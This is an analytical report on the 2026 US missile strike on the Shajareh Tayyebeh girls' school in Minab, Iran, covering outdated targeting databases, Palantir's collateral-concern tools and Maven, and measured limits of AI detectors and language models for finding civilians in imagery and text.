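The US military keeps its records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), a 1980s system that often relies on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs it. According to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine still treats MIDB as the authoritative source on military sites and population centres, and as the national database for target and no-strike lists. Congress's auditors found in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the switch is years late and staff now use both.

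The same database holds the target list and the no-strike list, so they are a weak check on each other. Suppose analysts filed a building as a naval facility and nobody noticed when a school moved in. The building will be on the target list and missing from the no-strike list, and comparing the two will show no conflict.

Several organisations share the job of keeping records current. DIA analysts give each site a "target coding", which labels it as a particular kind of target, and pass the coding to the command that will run the campaign. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplies satellite images. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times report by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, says that intelligence officers are supposed to check older DIA data against these images. Officers at the command are responsible for checking what they receive, but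 in the first days of a war they sometimes don't.

When many people are responsible for checking a target, each can assume that someone else has done it. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

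Analysts have struggled to keep up ever since. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, updating several thousand records took more than a year, even with satellites collecting new images for the purpose. Analysts prioritize the threats that most worry their superiors, and Barnes and colleagues report that Iran's navy was not among DIA's top priorities.

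The no-strike list has the same problem. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, says in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that people there knew the list was out of date. The centre was working to fix this until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

Sometimes an analyst notices a change, but it never gets recorded in the main database. At least two of the systems in which analysts write remarks about imagery have not fed into that database, according to people who know the systems. The targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems involved.

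### Palantir's Collateral Concern Check

Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches for protected places around a proposed target. *Collateral Concerns*, part of the company's software documentation, describes such checks as a deliberate step staff take before anyone approves an operation.

The user sets a radius around the target, for example 500 metres, and chooses which data sets to search within it. The search always includes the global no-strike list, and a user might add a list of hospitals from an aid organisation or the locations of mobile phones. Arnav Jagasia, a Palantir engineer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the company built the check to be "data agnostic", so it will search whatever the customer supplies. This part is an ordinary search by location and doesn't need a foundation model.

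AI can add to the information that a collateral concern check searches. In Target Workbench, the Palantir application where staff prepare targets, the optional AI tool draws on documents, videos and posts that a search by location cannot read. The user confirms or rejects each detection, such as a group of people sheltering in a building, and the confirmed ones can go into the next check. Commanders decide how many checks to run between nomination and attack. A later check can find places that somebody has added since the first.

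These choices mean that a check can come back empty even when there are civilians nearby:

- The radius may be too short. The explosions in Minab ran along a line of about 325 metres, and the school was the northernmost building hit. A 300-metre search centred on the building at the other end could have missed it.
- The data sets may not include the place. If the user adds none, the check relies entirely on the no-strike list.
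- A list may have nothing in it. In Palantir's *Collateral Concern List*, the link between a list and the places on it is optional, so staff could create a list and never fill it.
- The place may be on the map as a single point. Palantir's *Geometry-Based Collateral Concern Candidate* distinguishes places stored as outlines from those stored as points. A school entered as a point at its front gate could fall outside the circle while its playground lies inside.
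- The AI may have found the place, but the user rejected the detection or hasn't looked at it yet.
- Staff may have run the only check weeks before the attack.

A reviewer who receives an empty result should ask how it was produced, including the centre and radius of the search, the date of each data set, the number of detections still waiting for an answer, and when the check last ran.

Even with good settings, the check searches for protected places around a target but does not verify what the target itself is used for. A search centred on the Minab school would have found the school only if one of the data sets already listed it. The Pentagon has not said whether anyone ran the check there. Officials say that the staff who developed the target did not know the building was a school, so the school was presumably missing from the no-strike list.

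### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a building that had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the branch of Iran's armed forces that reports to the supreme leader. Its pupils included children of officers at the base and other local children, in a town where most people belong to the Baluch minority. The building's change of use was visible for years. Most of the dates below come from Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* and a New York Times investigation of satellite images. The 2019 entry comes from people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry.

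| Date | Evidence that the building had changed | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2015 | A wall separated it from the rest of the base | Satellite images |
| By 2018 | Murals covered the outer walls | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst wrote a remark about changes at the site | An intelligence tool with no link to the targeting database |
| 2025 | The school's website showed girls in class and at play | The open internet |
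| December 2025 | People appeared to be gathered in the schoolyard | Satellite images |

Satellite images also showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone, that it had three public entrances, and that someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt.

The Associated Press has reconstructed the morning of the attack, which was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. At about 9:40, bombs began falling on Tehran, and teachers in Minab called parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

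Local media reported that the attack happened at about 10:45. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, while Just Security describes three strikes. Commercial satellite images show that the attack also hit buildings on the base and a health clinic (Brumfiel and Hurt, 2026, *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive*).

Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. The most carefully documented count is from Airwars, a London-based group that tracks harm to civilians and spent months establishing who the victims were. It identified 157 people by name. Of these, 123 were children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 were school staff. Five were parents who each also lost at least one child. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168.

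### Why nobody corrected the record

The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg published a detailed account in September 2026, which Hindustan Times summarises. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery, heavy dependence on AI and cuts to civilian-protection staff. They also blamed the White House's demand for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

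The first chance to correct the record was in 2019, when the analyst wrote the remark. The New York Times reported that the analyst told one other person the building appeared to be a school. Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but none updated the database. In a letter to Hegseth, US Senator Kaine (2026) asks how the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns.

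The repeated reviews show how the date of the last review can mislead. A reviewer who opens a record, sees the words "naval facility" and approves it again makes the record look current without adding any evidence. The people checking a building learn more from the date of the newest image or report that shows how it is used.

Finding the error may not have required new images. The New York Times reported that targeting staff were using imagery that had not been updated in seven years. Images from early 2019 should already have shown the wall and the murals, so someone could have found the error by comparing the pictures on file with the label. But CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets, including data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old, so some of it could date from before the wall.

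Before the war, analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarises CNN's report. That is a reasonable way to avoid firing at a launcher that has moved, but it left fixed buildings largely unverified, and a fixed building can still change from a barracks into a school.

US doctrine provides another chance to catch such errors. Once a command has a target list, its commander may order "target vetting", in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this optional step for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before attacking Iran, but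 that it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

### What staff expected of Maven

Officials cited by Bloomberg said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, particularly the Maven Smart System, which they expected to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denies responsibility. It says that it doesn't own the data in the system, that spotting flaws in the intelligence isn't its job, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake.

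CNN's sources, by contrast, said that the platform used to develop targets had alerts telling staff to verify old information again, and that commanders set the alerts aside. Two sources told Cohen, for *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war. If this is right, at least some of the alerts worked and the failure was in how people responded.

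Both accounts could be true of different people. An analyst might have assumed that the software would catch a bad record, while a commander might have seen hundreds of age warnings and decided to go ahead. The accounts could also describe different kinds of alert. An undated Palantir brochure advertises alerts in Target Workbench for "the decay time of intelligence", meaning that the information is getting old. The software can produce such a warning from dates alone, but it needs evidence of the change to flag that a particular naval facility is now a school. A warning that applies to much of the target list does little to help staff find the one record that is wrong.

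These accounts do not show that AI chose the school. In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which looked more like ordinary human error. The building had also been labeled as military years before the Pentagon began adding language models to Maven in late 2024. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* likewise concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack. The later claim of overreliance concerns whether staff expected software to catch a mistake that people had made. Maven may still have helped move the compound up the list of targets, but the published accounts do not establish whether it did.

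### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported on the strike. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court would require, and the report is not binding.

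The mission considered the school clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes its conclusion that US forces struck the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission judged that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence and was reckless.

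Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, emphasises that the mission thought the US had intentionally targeted the school building and rejected the possibility that it was hit by accident during the attack on the base. The people planning the strike could still have believed that the building was military, and not known it was a school. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school, but that does not rebut the finding, because recklessness does not require such a purpose.

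According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts of officials who told Bloomberg, CNN and The New York Times about an outdated record. If there was also a report about a commander, correcting the record might not have stopped the strike by itself, but planners would still have had to consider that they were about to attack a school.

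Well before the mission reported, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The public evidence supports this argument. The school had a website and a wall visible in commercial satellite images, so it is difficult to call a check infeasible.

### What a model could have compared

Within days of the strike, reporters found signs that the targeting information was out of date. A foundation model might have helped analysts find the same signs earlier by comparing that information with other sources.

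The most direct method is to compare images of the same building from different years. An analyst could give a vision-language model the images from 2013 and 2018 and ask what had changed. A good answer would mention the wall, the missing watchtowers, the new entrances and the painted sports field. The analyst should then ask what uses of the building would explain these changes, and whether anything in the newer image shows current military use. Asking only whether the building is still part of the base might encourage the model to agree with the record.

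Targeting experts have also suggested an automated check that would compare targets with public maps such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. The Minab school appeared in a local business listing with a photograph of a sign reading "Girls School". When a listing includes coordinates, ordinary software can compare it with the target list. A language model is more useful when the listing is in another language or describes the location in words.

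School registers often need this kind of reading. The organisation that ran the Minab school had a network of 59 schools, and its website gave addresses for some of them. The girls' school was at "Resalat Blvd, Alley No. 9, behind Asef Brigade". A search by radius can't use that address until someone turns it into a position on the map. A language model could read the address and suggest the likely building for an analyst to confirm.

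The same address could also mislead an analyst who uses a model. The Asef Brigade is a missile unit, and the school network is affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard. If an analyst asked whether the site had links to the Guard, the model could correctly answer yes, and the analyst might take this as support for the strike. But neither the address nor the parents' jobs make a school a military objective. The analyst needs to ask who uses the building and for what.

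If the two systems had been linked, a simple rule could have brought up the 2019 remark without a language model, by showing each reviewer every remark about a location on the target list. A language model becomes useful when there are too many remarks to read and it has to pick out the few that suggest a change of use.

These clues are easier to spot after a strike. The reporters knew which building to examine and what it had been used for. A model would have to search thousands of sites without that information, and military bases also have sports fields and painted walls, so some of its warnings would be false. It would also miss some schools. A force would have to measure both kinds of error to know how much the comparisons help.

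They do have the practical advantage that staff can make them long before a war. The people updating records on North Korea needed more than a year for several thousand targets. A model could compare images and public listings for a whole target list every month, and analysts could start with the mismatches. Mark Cancian, a retired US Marine officer, told Reuters that the lesson of Minab was to review target lists periodically and more closely. Software makes that more practical, but only if people have time to examine what it finds and the authority to correct the record.

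### The re-review tool

Palantir built new tools for this purpose after the strike. A source told Bloomberg that the tools "re-review underlying intelligence" to find reasons to disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. Unlike the Collateral Concern Check, which covers the area around a target, these tools check whether the target itself is valid. In June 2026, the Pentagon also announced an effort to use AI agents for similar checks.

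A re-review tool can compare only the records it is given. If it had existed in February but could read only the labels and review history in the main database, it would have found a label saying the site was a naval facility, several later reviews that agreed, and nothing to contradict them. The analyst's remark was in a separate system. The school's website was on the open internet, and material from there normally reaches a classified network only if someone copies it across.

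People therefore have to decide which records the tool may read, and agencies have to be willing to share them. Sources told Cohen that the Pentagon and Central Command have increasingly restricted information that the armed services used to share widely. If the restrictions extend to analysts' remarks or recent imagery, a better model will not make up for the missing information.

For other buildings, the tool has very little evidence to compare with the record. The Minab school had murals, a website and years of satellite images, but a clinic that moved into a private house last month may have none of these. If the tool finds nothing wrong with the record of that house, a reviewer still needs recent evidence that the house serves a military purpose, such as a dated image or report showing who uses it now.

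## Looking for people in imagery and video

Even a correct target record describes only what a building is for. To find out who is there on a particular day, staff look at satellite images and drone video, and models can help them search. In clear daylight and open country, these models find many of the people in view. They do much worse in darkness, dust or smoke, or when people keep still, and nothing on the screen marks the people they miss.

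### How a model turns an image into an answer

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It then compares every patch with every other patch and updates the numbers, a step called self-attention. After many rounds, the numbers for a patch of bare ground also reflect the goalposts beside it and the row of classrooms behind. Convolutional networks, an older design, start with small patterns such as edges and combine them into larger ones. Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu (2024), in *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity*, found that transformers recognised schools better than convolutional networks in most of the ten African countries they studied, and that combining both designs worked best. They suggest that transformers did better because a school is a group of parts, such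 as buildings, playgrounds and open fields.

To make a detector, developers add a final stage that turns the numbers into boxes, labels and confidence scores. Somebody then sets a threshold, and the software hides every box that scores below it. With a lower threshold, the software marks more of the people in the image but also more bushes that look like people.

According to *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026), a VLM consists of a vision encoder, an alignment layer and a language model. The encoder, often a vision transformer, processes the image. The alignment layer converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. It writes everything as text, including the corners of a box or the size of a crowd, so it can write "12" without having located 12 people. *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary text training does not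 directly measure how far a count or a box is from the right one. An analyst who needs to check a count should ask for a box around each person.

Small figures can also disappear because VLMs often shrink large images before processing them. A person 40 pixels tall in a frame 4,000 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels tall, half the height of a typical patch, when the frame is shrunk to 800 pixels wide. *DroneGround* (2026), a system for identifying what drones are carrying, avoids this by running a detector first and giving the VLM an enlarged crop of each detection, but the VLM never processes anything the detector missed.

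### Satellite images and drone video

In the satellite images that Tingzon and colleagues used, each pixel covers about 60 centimetres of ground. A standing person seen from above would be roughly one pixel wide, so a model can detect buildings and vehicles at that resolution but not people. Drone video can show a person in much more detail, but the drone's height and the camera's angle keep changing, and people may still appear tiny. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes a data set in which some people measure only 2 to 20 pixels.

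Models trained on overhead images can still do poorly on drone images. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 35,491 questions about drone images, mostly concerning vehicles. Three models specialised for satellite and other overhead imagery scored between 0.1 and 8.3 out of 100, while the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scored 59.9. Formatting and age may explain part of the gap, since answers in the wrong format scored zero and the specialised models are older. On a subset of the tasks, Astra scored 15.8 points lower on images from the highest range, 80 to 120 metres, than on those taken below 40 metres, and 11.8 points lower when the camera pointed straight down than when it was tilted down by 30 degrees.

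### Finding small figures

Most public data sets for finding people from the air come from civilian search and rescue and often show volunteers or actors in open country. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) tested detectors on such images from 15 mountain locations that were not in the training data. YOLO11n, a small standard detector, found 45% of the people. When a larger model re-scored the 16 most promising crops from each image, the share rose to 54%.

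YOLO11n's threshold was set to allow one false alarm in every two images, but at the new locations the model produced nearly one per image. With the larger model's help, there were still 0.64 per image. At two images a second, an operator would see about 77 false boxes a minute, although many would mark the same rock repeatedly. A unit that moves to a new area therefore needs to recheck its thresholds.

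Scores also depend on how researchers choose the test images. Venkat and Anjali's own, much smaller detector found 33% of people in thermal images when the training data included other frames from the same recordings, but 12% when they held back whole recordings from training. A buyer who sees a high score should ask whether the test used places that were new to the model.

Clothing and movement seemed to matter a lot in footage that Venkat and Anjali shot themselves. YOLO11n ranked a person in red walking on pale gravel among its 16 best candidates in up to 92% of frames from 117 metres. It ranked a still person in earth-coloured clothes among them in at most 7.5% of frames from 60 to 117 metres. When the same person wore a bright vest, that rose to as much as 100% of frames from 90 metres. There were only a few clips, and pose, height and cover changed along with the clothes, so the test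 can't separate their effects. But a family sheltering from an air raid is likely to resemble the still person more than the walker.

Venkat and Anjali also report that Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy tried a detector on images from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had found 84% of the people in a standard set of mountain images, but it produced no useful lead from 18,759 frames of the search. It missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

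### Counting and describing people

Vision-language models (VLMs) tend to undercount. Wu and colleagues asked general-purpose models to count objects of a given kind in collections of drone images that include crowds, vehicles and animals. Depending on the model, 67% to 90% of the answers were too low. Gemini 3.5 Flash undercounted 88% of the time, and on the main counting task it was off by 73 objects on average.

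Wu and colleagues trained a small version of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL on drone images, which cut its average counting error from 76 objects to 23. It still undercounted slightly more often than not.

Small groups are easier to count. In artificial images, *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) found that most models were off by less than a tenth when there were fewer than ten objects, but the error grew steeply beyond 30. A model's count of four people in a yard is therefore more trustworthy than its count of 40 in a market. Newer models have not solved the problem. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 out of 100 for counting vehicles in a single image, while InternVL3.5-8B, a much smaller model, scored 67.

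Models' descriptions can also be wrong about direction and position. Wu and colleagues asked models which way people and vehicles were facing or turning, and where one object was relative to another. The best general-purpose model was right 36% of the time, compared with 96% for humans and 25% for guessing. An analyst should be wary when a model reports that a group is walking away from a target. Some newer models do better on part of this task. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 77 out of 100 for judging which way vehicles were heading.

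A model may also answer when it can't see the details that matter. Wu and colleagues covered four important details in pairs of colour and thermal images, and the two models they tested then did worse than with no images at all. What remained visible seems to have misled the models.

### Recognising schools

Some of the best published results on civilian buildings come from efforts to connect schools to the internet. Tingzon and colleagues, who work for UNICEF, trained models to detect whether a satellite image of a 300-metre square contains a school. In Senegal, the model found 99.7% of the schools in the test images, and 94% of the images it flagged contained one. However, the researchers had removed images in which the school was missing or looked the same as the buildings around it before testing.

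When the researchers ran the model across the whole country, its predictions matched 6,983 of 9,033 registered schools, or 77%. The model did not necessarily miss all the others, because some had wrong coordinates in the register and the researchers used a stricter threshold than in the test. Another 5,369 predictions matched no registered school, but some may be real schools that nobody had mapped.

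In *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning*, Elmimouni, Fourati and Alouini (2026) trained a detector on thousands of automatically labelled US images and then on 100 labelled by hand. It found 86% of the schools in the test, and 78% of the boxes it drew were correct. With only 50 hand-labelled images, it found 67%. They also tried SatlasNet, a model already trained on satellite and aerial images. With 50 labelled images, it found 83% of the schools, but it flagged buildings of every kind, so only about 2% of its boxes were correct.

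Elmimouni and colleagues also left ambiguous schools out of their test. These schools, including ones in converted barracks like the school in Minab, are the most likely to be mistaken for something else, and neither test shows how often a model would find them. The African models worked best in their own and neighbouring countries, and only a model trained on all ten countries did well in every one. A military would need to test its model on schools in the region where it plans to operate, including some that are hard to recognise.

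### Comparing images from two dates

CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* repeats the proposal for an alert when a site has changed since staff estimated the harm, but gives no error rates for such an alert. Zhou and colleagues tested a related skill, matching vehicles between two drone images of the same scene. When they pointed out a vehicle in one image, GPT-6 Astra found it in the other 97% of the time. But it scored only 49 out of 100 on counting the vehicles that appeared in both images, in only one, or in the two combined. It may therefore be poor at noticing that new vehicles have arrived, even if it can follow a single vehicle well.

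Even the 97% is weaker evidence than it seems that the model could catch a swap between a fighter's car and a civilian's. The vehicle was always present in the second image, so the model was never tested on recognizing that it had gone. The drone also took all the images of each scene in one session, usually about 15 minutes long. Over several weeks, shadows, seasons and bomb damage would change the scene too, and a useful alert would have to ignore most of those changes.

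### Darkness, smoke and rubble

Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, took two sets of daylight rescue images and simulated bad conditions in them. The authors, from Flower Mound High School, have released their code so that others can repeat the test. They ran three detectors of different designs, which had found 75% to 89% of the people in the original images. At the most severe setting for each condition:

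- in smoke, the detectors found 15% to 41% of people;
- in dust, they found 5% to 16%;
- in low light, equivalent to a dim dusk, none of the three found any of the 1,434 people.

On 300 real night-time drone images, one of the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Those images showed lit city streets, which look very different from the rescue scenes used in training, so darkness may not explain the whole failure. Further training on darkened images raised the share of people the detector found in simulated dusk to between 6% and 19%, but it then found 4 of the 759 people in the real night images.

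When the detectors failed, they usually produced no box. An operator would see from a misplaced box that something was wrong, but an empty frame looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector has stopped working.

Thermal cameras record heat, so they don't need daylight. In Venkat and Anjali's test, YOLO11n found 55% of the people in thermal images from recordings it had not trained on. They also describe an experimental drone that combined many thermal images to see past leaves and found 38 of 42 people hidden in forests. The drone flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of one metre per second, and the people kept still, so the method is better suited to finding lost hikers than to flying over a defended town.

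It is harder to judge from these results how well people can be found in rubble, because Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulate earthquakes only by adding dust, not collapsed buildings. Someone lying among debris may be partly covered and coated in grey dust, which would make them at least as hard to find as the still figure in earth-coloured clothes. A camera above the rubble cannot show anyone trapped inside it.

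### Protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and places specially protected under the Geneva Conventions. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that these emblems appear to be missing from the data used to train military models, or that the models treat them as background. It also says that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim about training data, because militaries publish little of it.

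A model that ignores markings can easily confuse aid workers with fighters. Aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. Many display their organisation's logo instead of the red cross, red crescent or red crystal, so a model would have to recognise a large and changing set of symbols. In April 2024, Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy from the charity World Central Kitchen, although the article does not establish that software played a part.

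Just Security proposes a pass-or-fail test that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm that a system can account for the aid groups working in their area. This seems achievable, since Lewis and Ilachinski report that emblem recognition proved useful in Australian field experiments, though they give no error rates.

The choice of camera limits any such test. CNA warns that modern military sensors often work in infrared, where coloured emblems are harder to see, so a thermal camera that helps a crew find people at night may not show a red cross on a roof. Size is also a problem, because an emblem one metre across covers less than two pixels in the satellite images that Tingzon and colleagues used. Most homes and schools carry no emblem, so failing to find one is not evidence that a site is military.

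### What an image cannot show

Better models won't find people who are not visible in the imagery. A roof or basement can hide a family from both ordinary and thermal cameras. A school playground may be empty because the pupils are in class. People can also arrive after the camera takes its last frame, so every result needs to show when the imagery was taken, and staff should trust it less as it gets older.

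Analysts also cannot tell for certain from an image whether somebody is a civilian. The detectors described above label people only as "person", and any further label depends on clothing, objects or behaviour. These can mislead, since a farmer may carry a rifle and a fighter may wear ordinary clothes. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting may depend on things that happened out of view. Analysts can therefore treat the same detection, such as six figures in a courtyard, as a reason to delay a strike or, if they expect a meeting of fighters, as a reason to go ahead.

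### How much a clear result is worth

Suppose staff use a model to screen 1,000 sites for civilians, who are present at 200 of them. If the model's miss rate is 10%, it misses civilians at 20 of those 200 sites. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it wrongly reports civilians at 40 of the other 800.

| | Civilians present | No civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports civilians | 180 | 40 | 220 |
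| System reports none | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The system clears 780 sites, but 20 of them (2.6%) have civilians present. If the force attacked all 780 without further checks, it would attack those 20 as well.

The 2.6% also depends on where the force is operating and in what conditions. In a more crowded area where 500 of the 1,000 sites hold civilians, the same system would clear 525 sites, and 50 of them, or 9.5%, would hold civilians. If smoke raised the miss rate to 50% at the original 1,000 sites, the system would clear 860, and 100 of them, or 11.6%, would hold civilians. In darkness so deep that the system detected nothing, it would clear all 1,000, and 20% of them would hold civilians, the same share as before the search.

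These are miss rates for sites, while most of the published tests count individual people. A force can't work out its miss rate for sites from a published score for people, because the two can differ widely. If a detector has an independent 50% chance of finding each of five people, it will miss all five only about 3% of the time. But five people in the same house are probably all indoors together, and then it will miss them all.

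Adding a second model would help catch the 20 missed sites only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. If their mistakes were independent, the second model would find civilians at 18 of the sites and miss two. But if the first model missed all 20 because the people were under a roof, a second model looking at the same images would miss them too. Staff would then be more confident because the models agreed, even though they had no new evidence.

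Adding a second detector helps in some conditions but not others, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani's low-light results show. In mild darkness, one detector found 45% of the people in a set of images where another found none, so using both would have helped. In the darkest images, all three detectors found nobody, and a fourth of the same kind would probably have done no better. A second model that only reviews the first one's crops is even more limited, because it can't find anyone outside them. In Venkat and Anjali's mountain images, the 16 crops sent for review contained 71% of the people, so the reviewing model could not have found the rest. Another kind of evidence, such as a thermal image, a list of shelters or a phone call to someone nearby, is more likely to reveal people the first model missed.

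Staff should never record "nothing detected" as "no civilians", because the search may not have been able to detect civilians who were there. Once "no civilians" is in the file, the next officer may enter a zero in the harm estimate.

A useful entry records the time of the image, the area it covered, the type of camera, the conditions, and the model and threshold. It also lists the places the camera could not see, such as the inside of a building. If the image was too dark or smoky for the model, the right entry is "not assessed". Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that an aircraft can measure the light around it, so software could make that entry automatically whenever there is too little light for the detector.

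## Searching reports, messages and social media for signs of civilians

Written sources may mention civilians whom aerial cameras can't see, such as a family in a basement. Residents post messages, officials publish lists of shelters, and aid workers report on the places they supply. LLMs can search far more of this text than analysts have time to read. The best ones find nearly all the place names in a report, but they are less reliable at locating them on a map, and they can't find people nobody has written about.

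### What text adds to imagery

Staff can learn from text who is inside a building and what is going to happen there. For example, an aid group's announcement might reveal that it will hand out food in a yard on Thursday, which a satellite image taken on Monday cannot show.

Each kind of text has its own weakness. An evacuation notice doesn't show that people left, and those who stayed may be too ill, old or poor to travel. A list of shelters suggests where they might be, if it is current. Aid workers' reports tend to be specific about places and numbers but can take days to appear. Residents' posts appear sooner but are harder to verify. *Hidden Persuasion* (2025) reports that Telegram became the main source of information for 44% of Ukrainians during the 2022 Russian invasion, and that its anonymity and light moderation also suited influence operations.

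### From a message to a point on a map

Suppose a resident writes in a Telegram group that about 40 people have been in the basement of the old school behind the mill since yesterday. Software has to take the message through six steps, and each has a typical error:

1. **Collect.** Software gathers posts from the channels that staff have chosen. It misses this one if the group is private or nobody chose it.
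2. **Translate.** "The old school" may come out as "the former school", which suggests a disused building.
3. **Extract the place and time.** If somebody forwards the message three days later, the model may count "yesterday" from the wrong date.
4. **Match to a map.** The town may have two mills, and the software picks the wrong one.
5. **Remove duplicates.** Thirty copies of the message may look like 30 reports. The software may also merge it with a message about a different school.
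6. **Show the source passage.** An analyst who sees only a summary, without the resident's own words, has no way to notice the earlier mistakes.

### Collecting and translating

Much of what happens in a war never reaches social media. *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (2023) describes a contest in which researchers tried to find and locate battles using about 326,000 English-language messages from six Russian and Ukrainian Telegram channels. The best-known source for checking such results is Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit whose regional experts record conflict events by hand. One system's results matched ACLED's only moderately, probably because many battles were never posted. A family moving into a basement is much less public than a battle, so messages are probably even less likely to mention it.

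News databases have gaps too. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) warns that GDELT, a large database of news events, under-represents local-language reporting in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

Dialect makes translation harder to trust. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, notes that the established Arabic tests use the formal written language and measure neither dialect nor local knowledge, but people in danger are more likely to write the way they talk. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) compares GPT-5's output with reference texts for 11 Arab countries. On a measure of how closely the wording matched, where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5 scored 0.37 for Egypt, 0.24 for Syria and 0.16 for Tunisia. A language model acting as judge gave it at least 4.4 out of 5 for every country, so some of the mismatch may be harmless differences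 in phrasing. A force can check whether the differences are harmless by having native speakers review translations of real messages from the area.

### Extracting what happened

Most published tests use reports of violence rather than reports of where people are sheltering, but the skills are similar. *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the widest test, contains 39,786 ACLED events from news articles in 20 languages. GPT-4o, without special training, had to identify the type of event and then fill in details such as the location and the number of deaths. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of correct answers a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

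| Language | Type of event | Always guessing the commonest type | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.2 | 31.0 | 85.2 |
| Arabic | 73.8 | 15.8 | 73.1 |
| Burmese | 71.4 | 19.0 | 70.9 |
| Hebrew | 76.2 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Persian | 83.8 | 63.2 | 83.6 |
| Somali | 80.4 | 49.4 | 72.1 |
| Ukrainian | 75.6 | 40.4 | 74.4 |

GPT-4o recognised the type of event about as well in Arabic or Burmese as in English, but it was clearly worse at the details, which matter more for finding civilians. It was worst at identifying who was involved. Even with a purpose-built search method, it scored 45.7 at matching the people and groups in an article to a database, and 20.0 for those absent from the training data given to other models. Over the whole task it scored 58.3, while a smaller model trained on these events scored 78.4. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the scores are a better guide to which parts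 are hard than to what current models can do. Semnani and colleagues conclude that the best systems could "augment (but not replace)" people who monitor the news.

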